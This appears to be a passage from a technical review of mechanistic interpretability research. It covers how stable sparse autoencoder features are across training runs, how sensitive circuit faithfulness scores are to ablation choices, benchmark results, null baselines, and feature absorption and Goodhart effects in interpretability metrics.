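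Paulo and Belrose (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, then paired their latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching. They did this once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, so shared latents need not be identical.

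Autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared 42 per cent of their latents for Pythia-160M, with a dictionary of about 33,000 latents, and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Adding more seeds increased the overlap only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many unmatched latents still had good descriptions, so a single run misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up activation space, but not a complete list of the features that the network uses.

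Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that the problem is real but argue that better training can reduce it. They propose that researchers routinely report the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which is the MCC from the synthetic tests with a second learned dictionary in place of the true features:

PW-MCC = (1/n) max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|.

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the decoder directions of paired latents, n is the number of pairs, and the maximum is over all one-to-one pairings. If three pairs have cosines of 1, 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.7.

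Song and colleagues reached a PW-MCC of 0.80 on Pythia-160M with TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest activations for each token. This is an average cosine, so it is compatible with the 42 per cent, which is the share of latents above a threshold. The published figures allow a rougher comparison, since about 83 per cent of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. However, that threshold is lower and applies only to the decoder, and the dictionary was half the size. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is close to a best case.

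Latents that were active more often agreed more closely between runs. The average cosine similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. Pairs with similar directions also had similar descriptions. A language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, and at 1.7 for the worst-matched pairs.

Tests on artificial data compared PW-MCC, which measures agreement between runs, with the recovery of the true features. When the dictionary had as many latents as there were true features, agreement closely followed recovery. With twice as many latents, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same feature and each run kept different ones. Features can therefore be right even when agreement is low, and two runs of the same method can agree because they made the same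 mistake.

The two papers also differ on which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU autoencoders trained with the penalty described in the background section than for TopK autoencoders. Song and colleagues found the reverse, and attributed the ReLU autoencoders' weaker result to their many rarely active latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 TopK autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 per cent of them. Roughly half of the latents had matches in at least 95 per cent, and about a tenth in 5 per cent or fewer. Longer training shrank this unstable group, but it still made up about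 8 per cent of latents after 10 billion tokens.

Their comparison of designs supports Paulo and Belrose, at least for GPT-2. At a similar L0, under 1 per cent of latents were unstable in ReLU autoencoders and about 10 per cent in TopK autoencoders, but the ReLU autoencoders explained less of the variance (0.83 against 0.89). JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, matched the best explained variance of TopK (0.90) with fewer unstable latents (4 per cent against 12), though at a slightly higher L0.

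The unstable latents mattered less to the network. They were active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned surface details such as fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction, removing four unstable ones for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable ones still harmed both the reconstruction and the network's predictions far more.

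However, the unstable latents together occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and largely the same dimensions in every run, so they were not pure noise. If several features lie in a low-dimensional subspace, different runs can find the same subspace but divide it into different latents, just as two people can agree on where a plane lies but draw different axes on it. In an artificial dataset with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane, the ordinary features reappeared in almost every run and the others in about a quarter. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2.

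Pooling several runs can make a dictionary more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. Its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary autoencoder, but the method requires training several autoencoders to produce one.

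## How are circuits scored?

Even a stable dictionary of features does not show which parts of a network produce a given behaviour. To find them, researchers propose a circuit and test it by ablation.

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues explained this behavior with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. They judged the circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality, which are still the usual criteria.

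### Three criteria

Faithfulness requires a score for the behaviour, usually the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a network gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities, so the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" is positive when the network prefers the right name. If m is this score,

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(ablated)) / (m(full) − m(ablated)).

Here m(full) is the score of the intact network, m(circuit) is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(ablated) is the score with everything ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network, and 1 means it matches the intact network.

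Suppose the full network scores 3.5. If researchers replace activations with their averages, the fully ablated network scores 0.5 and the circuit scores 3.0, so the faithfulness is 2.5/3.0, or 0.83. If they instead take the replacements from a sentence with other names, the ablated network scores −0.5 and the circuit scores 2.0, so the faithfulness is 2.5/4.0, or 0.63. The same circuit adds 2.5 to the ablated score both times, but the second ablation lowers the network's score further, leaving more to recover. Some studies skip the subtraction and divide the circuit's score by the full network's, which would give 0.86 and 0.57.

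A circuit is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the behaviour. As *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains, researchers test this by ablating random parts of the circuit and checking whether the circuit and the full network still behave alike. Suppose either of two heads can produce the behaviour without the other. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because ablating that head stops the circuit from producing the behaviour but doesn't affect the full network's behaviour.

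Minimality means that every part of the circuit is necessary. Without this criterion, the whole network would be the best circuit. The usual test is to remove parts and check whether behaviour changes. If the circuit contains two redundant heads, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the test must also remove them together.

A circuit's size can be measured in nodes (attention heads and other components) or edges (the connections between them). GPT-2 small has 156 nodes, of which 144 are attention heads and 12 are blocks of ordinary neurons, called MLPs. It has 32,491 edges if the three inputs of each head are counted separately. Edge counts from different studies are therefore comparable only if the graphs are drawn in the same way, which is also true for circuits in pruned or weight-sparse networks.

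### The ablation helps define the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much these scores depend on the ablation method. They listed six choices in an ablation, such as whether to replace nodes or edges, what to replace them with, and at which tokens. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

They then rescored the IOI circuit, which had originally recovered 87 per cent of the full network's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score. Replacing activations with those from another input instead of an average lowered it, and so did ablating at every token position. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated edges at specified token positions, recovered a median of well over 100 per cent of the logit difference.

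The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full network's. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 80 per cent, while dividing first gives 188 per cent. On single prompts, the IOI circuit's score sometimes reached tens of thousands of per cent, as can happen when the full network's logit difference is close to zero. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still differ from the network on many prompts.

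A tiny network with a known program illustrates why no single ablation is correct. The network computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's, and one of its connections carries only the characters' positions. Setting that connection to zero destroys the positions, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing its activation with one from another input supplies the same positions, so the connection can be left out. Three circuit-finding algorithms that replace activations this way had appeared to fail in earlier work, which compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and tested all three against the circuit for the matching ablation, which they recovered perfectly.

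In IOI, likewise, zero ablation tests for the whole mechanism, including the part that makes the network predict a name. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that part in place and tests only the choice between names. Scores of 0.83 and 0.63 under different ablations can both be right, because they measure different parts of the mechanism.

### Varying seven choices at once

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how far two competent analysts could diverge on the same network and task, again GPT-2 small and IOI. It varied seven choices: the objective used to find the circuit, the ablation, the source of the altered inputs, the evaluation metric, the threshold that sets the circuit's size, the prompt format and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. One of the seven options for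 the discovery objective crashed, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit that met the threshold.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Each statement gave the part of the network responsible for the behaviour and the circuit's size class. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of 72.5 to 73.8. The most common statement, at 41 per cent, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common, at 28 per cent, placed it in the late layers.

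| Pairs compared | Different statements |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 73.2% |
| Same ablation | 70.1% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, statement without size | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

No single choice explains the disagreement, but most of it disappears when the circuits have the same size. Size also distorts another of the study's main results, that the median pair of circuits overlaps by only 4 per cent. The overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges that lies inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of 0.1 per cent. According to the published sizes, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47 per cent of pairs, and this difference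 in size limits their overlap to at most 4 per cent.

The circuits did contain some information. The table shows that the statements they produced varied less than those from random circuits of the same size. This held only for circuits of up to 200 edges. Larger random circuits involve nearly every component, so they almost always produce the same statement.

To test whether the circuits are different routes to the same computation, Mahale checked whether they got the same examples right. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.015 and stayed below 0.05 at every size. However, the smallest circuits, a third of the total, were right on only about half of the examples, so they hardly explain the behaviour. The study covers one network and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M.

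### Sampling noise and rival explanations

Analysts who use the same settings can still get different circuits from different samples of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effect of ablating an edge varies between inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was about half its mean. Most studies use a faster approximation, edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges from the network's gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each activation. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

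They then created 100 new datasets by drawing examples from the original at random, with repeats (the bootstrap), and used each one to search for a circuit. Pairs of these circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 across three networks and three tasks. Rewording the prompts gave a higher overlap of 0.80.

Changing the settings could alter the circuit more. In one task, a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights had to complete a date with a later year. Two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that looked equally good, since they differed from the full network on 19 and 20 per cent of inputs. Yet they shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The low overlaps for IOI in the same network are less worrying, because every circuit found there differed from the network on at least 69 per cent of inputs and so failed as an explanation anyway.

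The study tentatively proposes calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. More data would reduce sampling noise, but it would not help if several different circuits are equally good, a problem called non-identifiability.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed that many different explanations can fit the same network perfectly, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that performed the task perfectly on their own. On average, there were 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. When the search started instead from two candidate algorithms, it found 159 places in the network where one of them fitted perfectly.

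Some of the 85 circuits presumably differ only by an unnecessary connection, and a minimality test would remove those. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the explanations to one. The median number of circuit interpretations also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks lowered the count, so the figures from these small networks may overstate the problem of multiple interpretations for language models, which perform many tasks. But the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

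### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) makes methods comparable by fixing the tasks, networks, replacement inputs and metrics in advance, though this doesn't establish that those choices are right. The tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The benchmark has one track for finding circuits and another for locating a specific variable in a network.

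In the circuit track, each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges. A node counts as all its outgoing edges, which puts circuits made of whole nodes at a disadvantage. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two metrics are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that perform the task better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out parts of the network that work against the right answer. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is 0 when circuits of every size match the full network. If f were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5, an excellent score, but CMD would be 0.5. CMD is therefore better for explaining what a network does, while CPR is better for finding the parts that help it perform the task.

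Both metrics give little weight to small circuits, which are the easiest to understand. For example, if a method's circuits are perfect with 10 per cent of the edges or more but recover nothing with 5 per cent or fewer, its CMD is only about 0.07.

EAP-IG-inputs, which averages gradients over several steps between the original and the replacement input, was the best method overall. On IOI its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Another test used a network trained to contain a known circuit and measured how often a method ranked a true edge above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71, and a closely related method scored highest, at 0.81. Exact ablation of one edge at a time scored only 0.28, although it had the best CMD for IOI in GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the ablation method used too few examples, and that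 effects measured one edge at a time do not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together.

The second track tests a hypothesis about a network's intermediate steps. Suppose a network adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. Researchers take the activations thought to represent the carry, replace them with those from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, and check whether the answer changes from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect. These are average scores across layers, in per cent:

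| Network and variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, position of the right choice | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 2B, continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, carried one | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) scored highest. It learns directions in activation space that make the swaps work, so the hypothesis guides its search. The comparison between neurons and sparse-autoencoder latents is fairer, because in both cases a trained mask selects which ones to swap. Latents scored below neurons in every average that the benchmark reports, although they led by a point in a few comparisons of the best layers. This is strong evidence that these published autoencoders are no better than neurons for isolating variables that researchers already have in mind.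 It does not test whether autoencoders can reveal features nobody had thought of. The low scores for the carried one could also be because the networks do not add by carrying.

### Later leaderboard results

Newer methods have beaten some of these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on both tracks. Combining several scoring methods gave the highest CPR for IOI in GPT-2, at 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between bootstrap samples. Its method matched or beat the best CMD on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 its CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for ordinary EAP. No method was best in every case, and many entries covered only some of the networks.

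On the variable track, adding a non-linear step to DAS raised the score for locating a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 58 to 70 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the network, so the gain needs further checks.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reported that RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two, compared with the original results. In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), the choice of metric changed which method scored better. The paper's method, JuntaLearner, had a better average CMD than its rival MAttr over twelve combinations of network and task, at about 0.24 against 0.92. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full network.

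An average can also hide how a circuit performs on questions the network gets wrong. In the benchmark's subtraction test, Llama 3.1 gets 944 of 1,000 questions right, so the other 56 hardly affect the score. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore computes CPR and CMD separately for right and wrong answers.

### What agreement across ablations can establish

These scores can be useful despite their sensitivity. Suppose the circuit with a faithfulness of 0.83 under one ablation and 0.63 under another has bootstrap intervals of 0.78 to 0.88 and 0.55 to 0.71, while random circuits of the same size never exceed 0.1. We could then conclude under either ablation that the circuit carries much of the behaviour, even though the exact score differs.

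Several methods apply this reasoning to single edges. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the search under many settings and sorts edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear. The result depends on which settings the researcher includes, and the tests covered only networks of one to two billion weights on short factual prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search on datasets with randomly deleted examples, and either includes a component, excludes it or abstains. It can guarantee that these decisions would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset, but the guarantee doesn't cover a change of ablation.

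Two papers provide evidence that such cores exist. In an image network, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that 34.5 per cent of edges appeared in at least nine out of ten repeated searches for the same class. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared 75 circuits from five language models and isolated the edges shared by each model's circuits. On its own, this core kept 71 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14 per cent in the much larger Pythia-1.4B. Random sets of the same number of edges did at least 200 times worse, so the shared core is clearly not an accident.

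Agreement of this kind supports the claim that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, but not that it is the only sufficient circuit. The 85 perfect XOR circuits would probably all still be perfect on resampled data. Méloux and colleagues point out that having several sufficient circuits need not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. It matters more for a claim about how the network computes its answer, or whether two architectures compute it differently. Researchers who make such a claim can look for other sufficient circuits, for instance by excluding the first circuit's edges and searching again.

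## Can a score be high without any gain in understanding?

Several circuit studies used random circuits of the same size as a null baseline. Without one, a reader cannot tell how much of a good score a random circuit would also achieve. If researchers train or select their tools on a metric, the score may also rise in ways that don't help anyone understand the network.

### Null baselines before autoencoders

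In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones and recomputed the saliency maps, a type of attribution map. Some methods gave nearly the same maps as before, so their maps could not be showing what the network had learned. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed testing probes on control tasks, in which each word has an arbitrary label. If a probe picks out nouns with 97 per cent accuracy, but a probe of the same design reaches 90 per cent on the control task, the probe can evidently memorise words, and the 97 per cent is weak evidence that the network represents nouns.

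### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomised-weight test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a control, they gave the trained models a new random vector for each occurrence of each token, so the input carried no information about the text.

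Their main metric, fuzzing, tests written descriptions of latents. A language model reads a description and a text with some tokens marked, then judges whether the latent is active on the marked tokens. In the largest model, descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained network, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. In the smallest models, the random copies scored lower, which fits an earlier finding that such scores could distinguish trained from random single-layer networks.

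The examples suggest that scores can be high because some latents detect a single word, which makes them easy to describe. In the untrained copy of the largest model, one latent responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". Even a network with random weights turns the same word into a similar activation vector each time, so an autoencoder can learn to detect it. The description of such a latent is correct, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network learned.

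Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained networks and the random copies when they used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over tokens. A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random copies, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy alone does not measure quality, because the control also had high entropy even though its latents followed no pattern that anyone could describe. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

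### Frozen baselines

Another kind of null keeps the trained network but limits what the autoencoder can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses three such baselines. The Frozen Decoder fixes the decoder's directions at random values and trains only the encoder. The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The Frozen Encoder fixes the encoder weights at random values and trains only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

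They trained these baselines and ordinary autoencoders on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with about 74,000 latents for Gemma and 131,000 for Llama. Their headline result is that the baselines match full training. The scores were 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which is RAVEL's disentanglement score. The table gives the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160:

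| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline achieved all the headline scores. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 on probing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 on editing. The probing gap of 0.03 is slightly below the minimum reliable difference that Chanin measured for single evaluations of that metric.

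Sparse probing and automated interpretation test only the encoder, which is fully trained in the Frozen Decoder baseline, so that baseline's success at probing is not very surprising. The Frozen Encoder is therefore the more relevant null for these two metrics. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretation, so that metric does respond to training. On probing, it scored 0.638, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so random detectors achieved more than 60 per cent of full training's improvement over chance. With 74,000 latents to choose from, at least one will probably correlate with almost any concept.

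Editing does use the decoder, and there the entirely random directions scored much lower than the trained ones. The Soft-Frozen Decoder matched full training, but its directions can still learn a good deal. Each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within the permitted distance of a given feature, so close alignment is very unlikely. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.681.

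The editing results on the other two layers are hard to interpret because the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5 (0 for "cause" and 1 for "isolation"). One Frozen Decoder on Llama failed completely, with zero explained variance and probing at chance, and still scored 0.485. A tie on these layers mostly shows that editing hardly worked for any of the autoencoders.

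Across all layers and designs, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines matched them, but the baselines came close enough to undermine the usual reading of these scores. If an autoencoder with a random half scores 0.69, a score of 0.72 is not enough to show that training found meaningful features, though it may still have found some. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the evaluations and not as a verdict against autoencoders.

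### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Explained variance was the only metric on which full training always gave better scores, but it is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial activation vectors made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. In the more realistic version of the data, the most frequent features occurred up to 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in this version, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent.

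The uneven feature frequencies account for part of this. Under the published distribution, the most frequent 8 per cent of features make up about 55 per cent of all activations, so an autoencoder can rebuild much of the data from them alone. But when all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK still explained about 67 per cent of the variance after recovering only 3 of the 3,200 features. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many combinations of twenty wrong directions add up to roughly the right vector.

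TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features in that second test. This is odd because it differs from BatchTopK only in limiting the number of active latents for each input instead of on average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gap between the two to the stricter limit, but it may also mean that the results depend heavily on details of training. On SynthSAEBench, they found that Matryoshka autoencoders recovered features worst of the four designs, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka did best. TopK also had no such advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions came about as close to full training as those of the other designs.

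### Scores based on human labels

Some metrics pass a null test. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, studied autoencoders trained on the outputs of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. They used photographs of birds that people had labelled with attributes such as a striped belly, and photographs of everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them.

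Their matching score measures how well a few latents together predict a label. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly, and one latent is active on 60 of them and on no others. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.6, so its F1 score is 0.75. The search then adds the latent that best fits the remaining 40. If that latent is active on 30 of these and on 10 other photographs, together they have a precision and a recall of 0.9, so F1 rises to 0.9. The search stops after three latents, or sooner if another one would not help.

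A latent could match a label for the wrong reason, for example because striped birds tend to sit among reeds. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute only, and defined

TAPAScore = Δ(added) − Δ(removed).

Each Δ is the average change in whether any latent matched to that attribute is active. If an edit from a plain to a striped belly activates the "striped" latents in 40 per cent of pairs and deactivates the "plain" ones in 30 per cent, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

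Both scores fell clearly for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three earlier metrics failed this test. The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are, hardly changed with training on either dataset. FMS, which trains a predictor to relate latents to attributes, failed on the birds but not on the everyday scenes. CKNNA, which checks whether images keep the same nearest neighbours after encoding, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

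This test used an untrained autoencoder, which is easier to beat than a frozen one because half of the frozen one is trained. Klotz and colleagues did not test frozen baselines, and their scores might also look less impressive in that comparison. The scores require labels for every concept of interest, and the study covers only image networks.

### Sparsity rewards missing activations

A metric that passes a null test can still mislead once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Researchers already train autoencoders to optimise two standard scores, reconstruction and sparsity, hoping to get one latent per concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that latents don't match concepts one to one when one feature always implies another.

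The word "short" starts with S. Let **s** and **t** be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", respectively. The activation vector for "short" is then **s** + **t**. In a readable dictionary, one latent has the direction **s** and another has **t**. Both are active on "short" at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty from the background section is 2λ.

A solution with a lower sparsity penalty gives the "short" latent the combined direction (**s** + **t**)/√2. With an activation of √2, this latent reconstructs the vector by itself, and the penalty is 1.41λ. Encoder weights of **s** − **t** keep the "starts with S" latent inactive on "short", since they give an activation of 1 for **s** and 0 for **s** + **t**. Nothing changes for other words. Training favours this solution because the reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower. L0 on this word also falls from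 2 to 1. The "short" latent has absorbed the general feature, and the "starts with S" latent now has an exception that its description doesn't mention.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, absorption appeared, but the two independent features were unaffected.

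They found the same pattern in published autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short", although the language model can spell that word. Another latent for forms of "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe found for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating this latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the right first letter. The ablation had no significant effect when they first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe.

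To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but for which none of the main latents for the letter activated. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest causal effect. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They tested hundreds of autoencoders and found absorption in every one. The rate was higher for sparser autoencoders and larger dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher than measured, because the metric misses cases in which a main latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorbed feature.

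Standard scores can fail to reveal absorption. It leaves the reconstruction intact and improves L0, and the description "words starting with S" still fits the examples on which the main latent is active. The missing activations matter when someone uses a latent as a detector. For example, a latent that appears to track deception might fail to activate on one kind of deception.

### Higher scores for the same explanations

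Scores for attribution maps can rise even if neither the predictions nor the explanations change. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They studied two common scores for explanations that highlight the important words of a text. If c(·) is the network's confidence in its original prediction, the scores are

sufficiency = c(highlighted words only) − c(full text),

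comprehensiveness = c(full text) − c(text without the highlighted words).

Suppose a network is 70 per cent confident that a film review is positive, and 40 per cent confident once the highlighted words are missing. The comprehensiveness is 0.3.

Texts with missing words are easy to recognise, so Hsia and colleagues trained a second network to classify each input as a full text, the highlighted words alone or the remainder. They used it in a wrapper around the original network. The wrapper returned the original prediction for full texts, full confidence in that prediction for the highlighted words alone, and zero confidence in it for the remainder. In the film example, this would raise comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7.

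On a dataset of film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of one common method from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the accuracy of the predictions. The score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that the best genuine method achieved without the wrapper. Sufficiency rose by only 0.05 on average, because the network was already confident when given only the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues also showed that a method that only encodes the predicted label in its choice of words could inflate EVAL-X, a metric designed to detect such encoding.

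Such a wrapper has to be built deliberately, as do changes like adding neurons to a layer to manipulate its CKA. But the experiment shows that these scores depend on how a network handles altered texts that it never encounters in normal use. Circuit faithfulness may have a similar weakness, since ablation can also produce activations that don't occur in normal use.

### Shallow circuits for deep computations

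Sparsity can also distort circuits built from transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. Researchers can then replace the layer with the transcoder and trace how latents affect one another. The resulting circuit is right only if the transcoder works in the same way as the layer.

Olah (2025) gave a simple counterexample in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal and, in Olah's words, very preliminary note. A transcoder was trained to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. The same vector, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), made up 5 per cent of the training data. Handling each input separately would require three active latents for this vector, so the transcoder learned a single latent for the whole vector, which lowered the sparsity penalty. The output was still correct, but the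 transcoder had memorised an example that the layer treats like any other.

In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The AI company Anthropic proposed this design so that a feature that persists over many layers needs only one latent. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found that the design also rewards transcoders for representing multi-step computations as sums of single steps.

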